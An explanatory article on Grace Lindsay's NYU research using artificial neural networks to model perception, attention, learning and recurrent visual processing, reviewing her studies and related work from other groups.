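# Grace Lindsay's research at NYU on neural network models of perception, attention and learning

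## What does Lindsay's lab study, and what does it count as an explanation?

Grace Lindsay is a computational neuroscientist, who studies the brain by building mathematical models of it, and an assistant professor of psychology and data science at New York University (NYU). According to The Transmitter's profile *Grace Lindsay*, she studied neuroscience at the University of Pittsburgh, spent a year in Freiburg, earned her doctorate in Kenneth Miller's lab at Columbia University, and then held a research fellowship at University College London. Her NYU lab opened in autumn 2022. Lindsay Lab's *Research* page lists two lines of brain research, modelling attention and "understanding neural systems", and a separate effort that applies machine learning to climate problems. Much of the work behind the two brain research lines predates the lab. Lindsay and Miller published their attention model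 in 2018, from her work at Columbia. In London, she ran experiments on recurrence, the connections that let a network keep processing the same input over time. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), her proposal to try out neuroscience's analysis tools on artificial networks, came out some months before the lab opened.

All of this work uses an artificial neural network in place of a part of the brain that researchers can't inspect and rewire freely.

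### Networks as stand-ins for sensory areas

An artificial neural network is a system of simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, come from training on a task. Each unit has a number called its activity. In the simplest design, the units are arranged in layers. A unit multiplies the activity of every unit in the layer below by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A layer's activity is then r = f(Wx + b), where x is the activity of the layer below, W is the table of weights, b is the constants and f is the function.

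Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, explain training with handwritten digits. The network takes an image of one digit and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Its weights start at random, so its first answers are worthless. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The training procedure calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight in the direction that lowers it. With one layer of weights and a squared error, the weight from input j to output i changes in proportion to (target − output) × input. A connection from an active input therefore grows if the output was too low and shrinks if it was too high. Deeper networks need backpropagation, which carries the error backwards from layer to layer. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only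 rewards for what it does, not right answers, which is closer to how laboratory animals learn their tasks.

Backpropagation is an unlikely account of learning in the brain, because each connection would need precise information about connections further downstream. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, suggests treating it as just another technique for fitting a model's parameters, without making any claim about how the brain learns. This defence works well for models of how adults see, but is weaker for models of learning.

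The usual model for vision is a convolutional network, an artificial neural network that applies the same small filters across a whole image, layer after layer. The design goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found two kinds of cell in the primary visual cortex of cats. Simple cells fire most for a bar at one orientation in one place. Complex cells also respond most to one orientation but tolerate shifts in position, probably because each one pools several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a working model based on this finding, and modern networks still follow its design. Each filter is a small grid of weights, and the units that apply it at different places in the image form a grid called a feature map. A pooling step then keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which makes the network tolerate shifts in position as complex cells do. After several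 rounds of filtering and pooling, the last layer has one unit for each category the network can assign. In 2012 an eight-layer network of this type, AlexNet, far outperformed its rivals at sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

The similarities described so far are weak evidence, because engineers built them in. As Lindsay points out, a convolutional network must also match the visual system in ways that nobody designed. Most of the evidence she reviews concerns representations, the patterns of activity with which a network or brain area responds to an input. In a 2014 experiment, researchers recorded neurons in macaques that were looking at pictures of objects, then predicted each neuron's activity from that of a network's units for the same pictures. The network's last layer best predicted the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the object-recognition pathway, and the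 layer before it best predicted V4, an earlier stage. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted neurons better. Other researchers used a network to design images that would make a chosen neuron fire as much as possible, and the resulting unnatural pictures did raise its firing above normal rates. But noise and blur usually impair networks more than people, networks rely on texture where people use shape, and the networks fit rodents much less well than primates.

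### Starting from a change in behaviour

A neuroscientist who has a model of a sensory area still has to decide what to do with it. In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Lindsay asks what neuroscientists should try to explain, and she begins with two common answers that she finds inadequate.

Some researchers look for circuits that recur across the brain and try to work out what each one computes. Lindsay objects that this has proved difficult, and that there is little agreement on what even the common structures are for. Other researchers start from mental capacities such as attention, memory or executive control and look for the mechanism of each. This approach is circular, because finding the mechanism of attention requires knowing which tasks rely on attention, and scientists often decide this by checking whether the tasks share a neural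 mechanism.

Behaviour is a better starting point, because one can ask which features of neural activity led to a response without first deciding which capacity the response belongs to. Lindsay narrows the question further, to cases where the same input to the same individual yields different behaviour. For example, someone misses a faint shape on a screen, gets a hint about where to look, and sees it on the next showing. Since the picture and the person are the same, the difference must come from a change in the brain's state. Learning, attention, arousal, adaptation, disease and ageing all provide such cases, as do trials on which a subject gets the answer wrong.

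The difficulty is that many things change in a brain at once. An experimenter who records from an animal in both conditions will find many neural differences. Any of them might be the one that matters, and some may be by-products. Testing this requires changing one and leaving the rest alone, which is easy in an artificial network but often impossible and seldom precise in living tissue. Unlike most traditional circuit models, the network also produces behaviour, so researchers can measure whether the change improves or worsens its performance on a task. Older hand-built models could also link a mechanism to behaviour, but they usually used simplified stimuli, and it is still unclear how well their findings apply to natural ones.

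Lindsay sees two uses for such a model. The first is to test a neural change that experimenters have already proposed. The modeller puts that change into a network that performs the same task and checks whether it is sufficient to reproduce the change in behaviour. The second is to find a possible cause for experimenters to look for in animals. The modeller gets a network to show the behavioural change, then searches inside it for what produced the change. Lindsay reviews two of other groups' studies of learning that show what each use can achieve.

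### Testing a proposed mechanism: replay

Someone who learns to tell cows from horses can still tell cats from dogs, but an ordinary neural network trained on new material quickly loses what it learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn all the material if the examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the brain protects its memories through replay, in which activity patterns from earlier experience recur during sleep and waking. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) adds a form of replay to an artificial network.

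The experimenters first taught networks the ten digits two at a time, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. They compared replay with other methods, including two based on a different idea from neuroscience, that connections important for old memories become harder to change. Those two failed badly, and only the networks trained with replay learned all the digits. (When the network was told at test time which pair a digit came from, every method worked.) The replayed images came from a second network that learned to generate digits resembling the earlier ones, rather than from stored copies, which a brain could hardly keep. The main network labelled these images, and the experimenters mixed them in with the new examples. Surprisingly little replay was enough. Replaying one image for every 128 new ones still beat all the methods without replay, and using crude images from a tiny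 generator made the results only moderately worse. This is probably because keeping a skill is easier than acquiring it. When the experimenters reset the network's weights before each new pair, so that replay had to teach the old digits again from scratch, a small amount of replay or poor images were no longer enough.

This simple version broke down on harder problems. On a series of 100 tasks, each with the pixels of the digits scrambled in a new way, its performance fell rapidly after about 15. It also failed on photographs from 100 categories, learned ten categories at a time. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore made it more like the brain:

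- They merged the generator into the main network as feedback connections, because replay in the brain starts in the hippocampus, which sits at the top of the cortical hierarchy.
- They let the network choose which category to replay.
- They silenced a different subset of units for each category or task during replay.
- For the photographs, they replayed internal activity patterns instead of pixels, on the ground that the brain does not replay memories all the way down to the retina.

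A fifth change, softer labels for the replayed examples, came from machine learning. With four of the changes, replay outperformed the best rival method on the scrambled digits, and combining the two methods gave an average accuracy of 90.4 per cent after 100 tasks. On the photographs, with all five changes, the same combination reached 34.4 per cent. Guessing would give 1 per cent, but a network trained on all the categories together still did far better than the combination. Removing the changes one at a time showed that replaying internal patterns mattered most.

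Lindsay treats the small amount of replay needed as a reason to think the mechanism is plausible for a brain. The study shows that replay can protect against forgetting, as people suspected, without perfect storage of the past. The test of sufficiency is limited, though, because the model reproduces only the general fact that people keep old skills while learning new ones, and the study doesn't compare it with forgetting curves from people or animals. The result also doesn't count against the stiffening of connections as part of the brain's solution, since the best scores came from combining it with replay. The model leaves out the temporal order of the original experience, which replay in the brain follows, as van de Ven and colleagues point out.

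### Finding a mechanism: values in a composite task

Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, studied how animals build new skills from old ones. Over two to three months, mice learned two separate tasks. In one, they used a joystick to steer an object with a light on it to the centre of a small arena. In the other, they licked a water spout on a stationary object when its light was on. In the composite task that followed, the spout was on the movable object, and the mouse had to steer it within reach and lick. Trained mice generally mastered this within one session, while mice without the earlier training did not. From early on, the trained mice steered the object towards the near edge of the arena, where they could reach it, instead of to the centre, so they were not just repeating the two old routines in order.

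Makino trained artificial agents on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. Each agent included a network that estimated action values. The value Q(s, a) is the future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. To start an agent on the composite task, Makino averaged the action values it had learned on the two earlier tasks: Q(composite) ≈ ½ [Q(task 1) + Q(task 2)]. These agents learned quickly. Agents that started from the larger of the two values learned no faster than agents starting from scratch.

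In the networks, Makino found units whose activity followed the values from the first two tasks, and tested them by ablation, silencing chosen units to see what the network can no longer do. Silencing all of them (11.3 per cent of units for movement and 14.0 per cent for licking) slowed the learning of the composite task, as did silencing half of them. When Makino silenced an equal number of other units as a control, the agents learned as fast as those with no units silenced (P = 0.83 for the difference, with six agents). Without this control, the slower learning could be explained by the loss of about a tenth of the network's units, regardless of which ones they were.

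What makes this a case of generating hypotheses is that Makino then went back to the mice and imaged neurons across five regions of cortex. The share of neurons that tracked the value of moving the object rose with training from 1.3 to 5.1 per cent, against chance levels of 0.6 and 3.0. Averaging also makes a more particular prediction. Some cells should respond at two places during the composite task, the reachable spot and the centre of the arena, even though the centre no longer brings any reward. In the agents 22.2 per cent of units did so, twice the chance level. In the mice the figure was 20.7 per cent against 16.1 expected by chance, which is statistically solid but a good deal less striking. A further prediction concerned behaviour. Agents whose early training did not encourage random variation in their actions got no benefit from it later, and when Makino changed the first task so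 that mice moved in a more stereotyped way, they too learned the composite task more slowly. (The change may also have deprived them of other useful experience, as Makino concedes.)

However, Makino did the silencing only in the networks; in the mice, Makino recorded neurons and altered the training. The study therefore shows that value-coding neurons cause the fast learning in the agents, but only suggests that they do in the mice. Lindsay reports that in an earlier study of a related task, experimenters from the same laboratory perturbed neural activity in mice as well as in networks, and confirmed the role that the network results had suggested.

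Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, search for causes in much the same way, though they don't study brains. Lindsay recommends their methods to neuroscientists. One of her examples is a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then tried to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Linear readouts, a common tool in neuroscience, did poorly, and nonlinear ones did better. When the researchers altered the activity so that the nonlinear readout gave a different board, the model's moves changed accordingly. This last step interests Lindsay because a readout alone would show only that the information was present, not that the model used it.

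### Trends, benchmark scores and the problem of the two clocks

For about a decade, the dominant practice in the field has been to train a network on a demanding task and then measure how well its activity predicts recordings from the brain. Brain-Score, the best-known scoreboard, combines many such measurements to rank networks. Lindsay grants that this work has established strong connections between networks and brains, but adds that it often leaves unclear how the networks achieve the match. She does not require an exact numerical fit to neural activity or behaviour in her own work, but she wants a model's performance to rise and fall under the same circumstances as in people or animals, and she wants to know which change inside the network made it do so.

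The sharpest criticism of the benchmarks is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022). They argue that a model can predict the brain's responses well without sharing its mechanism, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock though the two have nothing in common inside. Some of the group also trained a network on photographs to which they had added small patches of pixels that gave the category away, and the network learned to classify by the patches. For certain placements of the patches, its representations resembled those of macaque IT as closely as those of normally trained networks did. This shows that a network can score high while classifying images in a way no monkey does. It does not show that the usual high scores are spurious, because the experimenters chose those placements to produce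 the resemblance. A more practical weakness is that Brain-Score's comparison with IT rested at the time on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, which vary one thing at a time to test a hypothesis about the cause.

Lindsay was one of the fifteen signatories of *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a reply to critics of these models. They accept that current networks fail to explain many findings from psychology. But they argue that because a network can in principle implement any computation, such failures refute particular models rather than the whole approach, and each failure shows modellers what to repair. They also reject the choice between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because both test a model's predictions and a good model should pass both.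 This is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that two systems, like two clocks, can produce the same output by different mechanisms. They concede that studies with large sets of natural images risk inconclusive results, because the studies weren't designed to decide between mechanisms. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) repeats the charge that the field does too little severe testing, and describes a network that classifies a figure the same way after its upper part is moved to the bottom, whereas people change their classification.

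Lindsay's method answers part of the objection. It is the kind of controlled experiment Bowers and colleagues ask for, except that the experimenter controls the inside of the model. Researchers therefore don't have to infer from a correlation which units mattered to Makino's agents. When the neural change comes from recordings in animals, both the mechanism put into the model and the behaviour it produces are tied to biology.

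Inferences from the network to the brain are still open to challenge. Two systems can show the same trend for different reasons, and a trend is easier to match than a full set of measurements. In Lindsay's own London experiments, several forms of recurrence all reproduced the trend in human object recognition, although the activity inside the networks differed. The method also needs a network that resembles the visual system, and much of the evidence for that resemblance comes from the prediction studies that Bowers and colleagues distrust. A successful sufficiency test therefore shows that a neural change could produce the behaviour, but finding out whether it does so in the animal requires further experiments on animals.

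Lindsay acknowledges several limits to her approach. Artificial networks rarely include the physiology of cells, and their units do not correspond one to one with neurons, so they cannot explain the brain at the cellular level. They can explain it at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, by describing how populations of neurons represent information and transform it on the way from input to behaviour. Assigning those steps to particular brain areas requires a model deliberately tied to anatomy. Most of the networks also have no body and only one sense, which may matter for behaviour outside the laboratory. Even proof of a mechanism in a network "only provide[s] indirect support", in her words, for its role in the brain, and she considers better ways of manipulating real neural circuits crucial for getting stronger evidence.

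## How can changes in neural activity make attention work?

Attention is the ability to favour the sensory information that matters for the current task, and is one of the changes in brain state that Lindsay wants to explain. Spatial attention favours a place, and feature-based attention favours a property, such as a colour or a kind of object, wherever it appears. Both work without eye movements. When an animal shifts its attention, its neurons' firing rates, their noise and the correlations between them all change, so any of these changes could be the one that improves detection.

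### The feature similarity gain model

In 1999, the neuroscientists Stefan Treue and Julio Martinez-Trujillo proposed the feature similarity gain model, in which attention multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a factor called its gain. The gain depends on how well the neuron's preferences match what the subject is attending to. When someone searches a cluttered table for a blue phone, neurons that prefer blue should respond more strongly than usual, and neurons that prefer other colours more weakly. This should happen across the whole visual field, not only where the phone is. The model treats location as another feature, so neurons that respond to an attended place also fire more strongly.

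Recordings from MT, a brain area that processes motion, fit the rule. Neurons there were on average 7 per cent more active when the subject attended to their preferred direction of motion, and less active by a similar amount when the subject attended to a non-preferred direction. But such recordings can't show whether changes of this kind and size are enough to improve performance. In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system* (2018), Lindsay and Miller tested this at Columbia by making these changes in a neural network.

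### Searching for objects with the gain turned up

Lindsay and Miller used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its last layer with 20 yes/no detectors, each for one category, such as wall clocks or artichokes. They trained the detectors on ordinary photographs but tested them on harder pictures, made by laying two photographs transparently over each other or arranging four in a grid. Half the test pictures contained the object, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Without attention, the detectors got 64.4 per cent right on the overlaid pictures and 55.6 per cent on the grids.

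To apply the gain model, Lindsay and Miller needed a number for how much each feature map prefers each category. Their tuning value is

f = (average response to the category − average response to all images) / standard deviation of the responses to all images.

A map with f = 1 for clocks responds to them one standard deviation above its average. When the network searches for clocks, attention multiplies the activity of every unit in the map by 1 + βf, where β is the overall strength of attention. This raises activity in maps with a positive f and lowers it in maps with a negative f. The average size of f was 0.38, so at β = 0.75, roughly the best strength at the later layers, attention changed activity by an average of 0.75 × 0.38 = 0.285, or 28.5 per cent.

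Lindsay and Miller applied this to one layer at a time. At the last convolutional layer, accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid pictures and 22.8 on the grids. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller chose the strength that worked best for each layer and category. With modest attention, the network found more of the objects with few extra false alarms. As attention grew stronger, the network reported more objects that weren't there, until it did worse than with no attention. Scaling all the maps by the same amount did not help, and reversing the sign of the tuning values reduced accuracy, so the benefit depended on which units became more active.

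Attention helped less when it was applied at earlier layers. This agrees with recordings from the brain, where attention has weaker and less reliable effects in the primary visual cortex than in later areas such as V4. Results from a second task, detecting striped patterns (gratings) of a given orientation, are evidence against the idea that late layers do better only because their units have stronger preferences. Preferences for orientation were strongest in the middle layers, but attention helped most at a late one, where it added 14.4 points.

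Lindsay and Miller also used the gratings to compare feature-based attention with spatial attention, which they modelled by raising activity in one quarter of each feature map and lowering it elsewhere. Spatial attention mainly improved the network's ability to tell pictures with the target from pictures without it. Feature-based attention lowered the threshold for answering "yes" more than spatial attention did, because it pushed the representation of every picture towards the target. Experiments on people have found a similar difference.

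### A unit's preference is a poor guide to its role

Boosting the units in an early layer that prefer clocks does little to help the network detect clocks. To find out why, Lindsay and Miller compared each feature map's tuning value with its gradient value. The gradient value shows how the map's activity should change to make the network more likely to answer "clock". They calculated it using backpropagation, applied to activity instead of weights.

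The two sets of values agreed only loosely, with a correlation that rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to about 0.5 in the last. The correlation was above chance at every layer, so a unit's preference carries some information about its role. But even in the last four layers, some maps that responded strongly to a category had negative gradient values for it, which means that boosting them made the network less likely to report that category. For example, a map might respond to clocks because they are round, but count as evidence for a plate.

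When Lindsay and Miller set the gain by gradient values instead of tuning values, attention worked significantly better in the middle layers (5 to 8 for overlaid pictures, 5 to 9 for grids) and equally well at the end of the network. Activity in later layers explains the difference. Boosting the units that preferred an orientation in one layer did not reliably make the units that preferred it in later layers more active, and the pattern that the gain model describes faded. This is also why attending at all layers at once was no better than attending at one. With gradient values, the changes looked little like the gain model in the layer where Lindsay and Miller applied them, but closely resembled it by the final layer. An experimenter who finds the gain model's pattern in one brain area therefore can't conclude that attention acts on that area by that rule, because it may act on an earlier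 area by a different rule.

Lindsay and Miller propose recording the same neurons during two tasks to find out whether the brain boosts neurons according to their preferences or their usefulness. In both tasks, an animal sees two gratings that differ in colour and orientation, and a cue tells it which orientation to attend to. In one task it reports whether that orientation is present, and in the other it reports the colour of the grating that has it. If the boost depends on preference, each neuron should get the same boost in both tasks, because the cue is the same. If it depends on usefulness, the boosts should differ, and in the network the gradient values for the two tasks were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated.

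The existing data don't rule out either account. In one group of V4 neurons, the correlation between preference and the effect of attention was 0.52, so something besides preference probably matters. Lindsay and Miller add that a brain could learn gradient-like targeting fairly easily, by strengthening feedback connections to the lower neurons that helped make a higher neuron fire. They find it harder to see how feedback could learn to target neurons by their preferences. This makes the gradient account plausible, but the experiment is needed to confirm it.

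### Are the changes in the brain large enough?

The network's 28.5 per cent change in activity can't be compared fairly with the 7 per cent recorded in MT, because the network started from no attention at all, while an animal doing any task already has raised responses. Lindsay and Miller therefore turned to published experiments in which people detected objects with or without a cue naming the object, and looked for the strengths at which the network produced similar rates of correct detections and false alarms. On average these were β = 0.37 without a cue and β = 0.51 with one. The difference in activity is (0.51 − 0.37) × 0.38, or about 5 per cent, which is close to what experimenters have recorded in animals.

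Gain changes of a realistic size can account for the human results. The monkey data are a harder test, because only they include both behaviour and recordings from the same task. The monkeys had to notice a change in orientation, and attention improved their performance. To reproduce the improvement between low and medium attention, activity in the network had to change by about 12 per cent, roughly three times the 3.6 per cent recorded in V4. Lindsay and Miller suggest that changes in the correlations between neurons, or in areas outside V4, account for the rest of the improvement.

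Changes in receptive fields, the parts of the visual scene to which neurons respond, may also contribute. During spatial attention, receptive fields shrink and shift towards the attended place, and neuroscientists have suggested several ways in which this could sharpen perception. In animals, these changes happen together with the change in gain. Fox, Birman and Gardner (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, separated the two in a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. They first had seven people look for objects in grids of four pictures. With a cue to the correct quarter, people needed to see the grid for 38 milliseconds to reach a set level of sensitivity, compared with 155 milliseconds without the cue.

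Fox and colleagues then multiplied the network's input from the cued quarter. Detection improved, and receptive fields shrank and shifted much as they do in animals. In further versions, they kept one of these changes (the shifts, the shrinkage or the gain) and removed the other two. Only the gain improved detection, and removing it at the last stage eliminated the improvement. The changes in receptive fields were therefore a side effect, at least in this network. The gain worked even though they applied it at the first layer, where Lindsay and Miller had found that feature-based attention had little effect. This is probably because a convolutional network preserves the layout of the image from layer to layer, so a boost to one place stays there, whereas each layer combines the previous layer's features into new ones.

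The gain required is again far larger than any that attention produces in real neurons. To match the human improvement, the network needed a fourfold gain, which raised its score from 0.71 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fox and colleagues point out that the brain can exaggerate differences in activity in ways their network can't. When they raised each unit's activity to the power of 3.8 and rescaled the layer, a gain of 1.1 became an effective gain of 1.37 after one layer. Repeating this over several layers could produce a larger gain, but they did not test detection in a network built that way.

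### Does the same mechanism work for hearing?

People can follow one voice among several at a noisy party. *How bio-inspired attention affects task performance in visual and auditory models*, a poster by Song and Lindsay from the NYU lab, tested whether gain could explain this too. They applied the 2018 method to VGGish, an auditory network with six convolutional layers, using mixed recordings of two people speaking digits. In one task the network had to report whether a certain speaker was present, and in the other it had to report the digit that speaker said. They also ran two visual tasks on VGG-16. Attention again helped in the visual tasks, and more so at higher layers, but it did not improve performance on either auditory task.

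Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) at MIT got a very different result in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*. Their network first received a short clip of one talker, then a mixture of that talker and other sounds, and had to identify the word the talker said in the middle of the mixture. At every stage, the network stored its average response to the clip. While processing the mixture, it turned up the features that had been active for the clip and turned down the others. Griffith and colleagues trained the rule for setting these gains together with the rest of the network, on nearly four million examples, instead of calculating the gains from tuning values.

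The trained network selected voices about as well as people do and made similar mistakes, such as reporting the wrong talker's word more often when both talkers were of the same sex. Griffith and colleagues also used the network to predict effects that nobody had looked for. In the network, moving a distracting voice to the side helped much more than moving it up or down, and a target voice straight ahead needed less separation from the distracting voice than a target off to one side. Experiments on 33 and 28 people confirmed the two predictions.

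Several differences could explain why gain worked here and not in the NYU experiment. Griffith and colleagues trained on sound for two ears, so their network could learn to use location, but location can't be the whole explanation because the network also matched people when both ears received the same signal. Song and Lindsay changed only one layer at a time, but that isn't enough to explain the difference either. When Griffith and colleagues trained a version with gain only at the earliest stage, it still accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in human performance across all the experiments, against 96 per cent for the full network. With gain only at the last stage, the figure fell below half. Training is the more likely reason, because Song and Lindsay added gain to a network that had already learned its features, and its training hadn't required it to keep two voices apart. If its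 feature maps mixed the speakers together, turning up some of the maps would boost both voices. Testing this would require retraining the auditory network on mixtures and then applying the same gain.

The MIT results are weaker evidence that attention needs gain. A version that received the clip as an extra input, with no built-in gain, still accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, and Griffith and colleagues think that a larger version with more training might do as well as their model with gain. They also found that the attended voice dominated the network's activity only at late stages, although gain operated at every stage. Late effects of attention in the brain may likewise reflect where the useful features are rather than how far down the attention signals reach.

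Networks can learn where to apply gain in vision, too. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which feedback connections multiply the activity of earlier layers. The network was trained to recognise objects and mark their outlines. In one task, it had to name whichever of eight digits an arrow pointed to, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. It attended first to the arrow and then to the digit, although its training on this task supplied only the digit's name. The multiplication was part of the design, so the study does not show that a network would develop gain on its own.

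### Attention without an attention mechanism

Networks with no attention mechanism pose a more serious challenge to the gain model. Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained small convolutional networks to detect a target, a tilted line that could appear on the left or right of an image. A box also appeared on one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80 per cent of the time. The trained networks detected the target better inside the box than outside it, as people do. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks* (2024), they suggest that such effects might follow simply from learning to be accurate, which could explain why animals without a neocortex, such as archerfish and fruit flies, also show them.

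Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2025), in *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, examined all 1.8 million units of ten such networks. Early units responded to the line or to the box, and many later ones responded to the two together. Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, attribute the effect to these combination units. Because the line usually appeared with the box, the networks learned to rely on them, but they don't help when the line appears alone. Some units behaved in ways that neuroscientists had not reported, such as responding to line and box on one side while being inhibited by them on the other. Srivastava and colleagues found cells of this type when they reanalysed old recordings from the superior colliculus of mice, a midbrain area involved in vision.

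So better detection at a cued place isn't by itself evidence of a dedicated attention mechanism, and gain can produce such an improvement but isn't necessary for it. But the finding doesn't make gain redundant. Chapman and Denison give two reasons why learned combinations can't explain attention in general. First, people can use a new cue immediately, without training. For example, someone who learns that their taxi is red starts looking for red cars. Second, people do worse at unattended places even when a later cue tells them which place to report on. A network trained on that task would gain nothing from using the first cue.

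The two kinds of model also explain different things. In Srivastava's networks the box is part of the picture, so better detection comes with a change in the input. Lindsay and Miller kept the picture the same and changed the state of the network, which is the kind of case Lindsay wants to explain. Their method can also switch from clocks to artichokes without retraining, but only because they calculated the tuning values for both beforehand.

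### Attention in vision-language models

The lab has since turned to vision-language models, networks that take in images and text and answer in words. These models can receive a new instruction with every picture, so researchers can use them to test the flexibility that Srivastava's networks lack. Lindsay Lab's *Postdoc Position* (2025) advertised a two-year post, funded by Longview Philanthropy, to study the models' strengths and weaknesses at attention and compare them with people. The advertisement defines attention as the ability to guide sensory processing flexibly, because the word is also the name of a standard component of these models. That component sets how much each part of the input draws on the other parts. The lab does not appear to have published results from this project yet.

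*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study from outside Lindsay's group, compared the attention weights of four models with the eye movements of 49 people who looked at the same images for two different tasks. The models with older, recurrent text generators matched people's gaze better, but their weights hardly changed with the task. The models with newer, transformer text generators matched it less well, and their weights changed more. A model's attention weights can therefore resemble human gaze without showing much of the flexibility that Lindsay means by attention.

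Brian Song and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, instead examined how the models represent objects. They found that the later layers amplify whichever object attributes the instruction makes relevant, and they showed by intervening on this amplification that it affects the models' answers. This resembles the late-layer gain that Lindsay and Miller added by hand, but these models learned it in training.

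## What do extra processing time and different training do to a network?

People can recognise an object in a clear picture after seeing it for only 20 milliseconds. If the picture is noisy or partly covered, they make many more mistakes after such a brief look, but improve when they have more time to process it. Experimenters control this time by backward masking, in which they show a picture and then, after a delay, a meaningless pattern that interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. A longer delay does not change the picture, so the improvement must come from further processing.

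The usual explanation is recurrence. A single feedforward pass, from the first visual area to the last, seems to be enough for a clear picture, and recurrent connections let the brain keep working on a difficult one. These connections are either lateral, linking neurons within an area, or feedback, running from a later area to an earlier one.

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) showed people 24 pictures of objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds, and trained classifiers to identify the object from brain recordings. From about 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the classifiers did better with the late mask. Classifiers trained on one condition also did much worse on the other, so the extra processing changed the form of the representation as well as its strength.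 This reasoning relies on the assumption, made in most masking studies, that an early mask disrupts recurrence and spares the feedforward pass.

Such experiments show when and where recurrence matters, but not how it helps. Processing the same information again could in principle just make the visual system more confident in its first, wrong answer.

### Four ways to add recurrence

In London in 2022, Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani, in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies*, compared several ways in which recurrence could help. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise clean images of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 1,024 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. They then froze its weights and added recurrent connections that changed activity in the first layer. They tried four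 kinds:

- Predictive feedback runs from the second layer to the first. Lindsay and colleagues trained it on clean digits to reconstruct the first layer's activity from the second layer's, and the network adds this reconstruction to the first layer's actual activity.
- Surround suppression is a fixed lateral filter. Each unit excites its near neighbours in the same feature map and inhibits those slightly further away, as happens throughout the visual system.
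- Task-trained feedback also runs from the second layer to the first, but backpropagation sets its weights to improve the classification of clean and degraded digits.
- Task-trained lateral connections link units within the first layer, and their training is the same as for task-trained feedback.

Freezing the original network ensured that a single pass was enough for clean digits, as it is for people. When Lindsay and colleagues instead trained networks with recurrence from the start, on both clean and degraded digits, the networks needed several steps even for clean ones. Freezing also let them compare the effects of different connections on the same units. They repeated the experiment with five starting networks, each trained from different random weights.

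They degraded the digits with pixel noise, blur, low contrast or small blocks covering parts of the image. They trained the task-trained connections on digits degraded enough that the frozen network got roughly 60 per cent right, and ran most of their analyses at a harder level, where the frozen network got about 35 per cent right.

All four kinds of recurrence improved accuracy over time, while random recurrent connections did not. The task-trained networks improved most, which is unsurprising because only they had been trained on degraded digits. They improved on all four types of degradation, whereas predictive feedback helped significantly only with pixel noise and blur.

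### The same improvement by different routes

The two task-trained networks resembled each other most, even though one had feedback connections and the other had lateral ones. They tended to give the same wrong answers, and their recurrent connections changed the first layer's activity in similar ways. How Lindsay and colleagues trained the connections mattered more than where the connections ran. The anatomical difference was modest, though, because both kinds of connection acted on the first layer and the feedback came from only one layer above.

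To find out how the networks improved, Lindsay and colleagues measured whether recurrence made the response to a degraded digit more like the response to the clean version. Their measure of de-noising is

d = r(clean, degraded after recurrence) − r(clean, degraded before recurrence),

where r is the correlation between two patterns of activity, and "clean" is the response to the clean digit on the first pass. A positive d means that recurrence moved the representation towards the clean one.

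As its design suggests, predictive feedback cleaned up the first layer's response, which made the later layers' responses cleaner too. Task-trained recurrence mostly made the first layer's response less like the clean one, yet the later layers' responses still became cleaner. The recurrent connections acted only on the first layer, so the improvement in later layers must have come from changes to the first layer that looked harmful.

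A second measure, dimensionality, helps to explain this. Activity in a layer can vary in many independent directions, and the participation ratio estimates how many it uses:

PR = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …),

where each v is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in ten directions, PR is 10, and if it varies in only one, PR is 1. Predictive feedback reduced the first layer's dimensionality, as one would expect if it pulled degraded digits back towards the patterns for clean ones. Task-trained recurrence and surround suppression increased it, spreading the responses into directions that the frozen network had hardly used. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that this gave the first layer more ways to influence the second. The task-trained networks may also keep track of how an image is degraded and classify the digit in light of that, instead of discarding the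 information, but Lindsay and colleagues did not test this.

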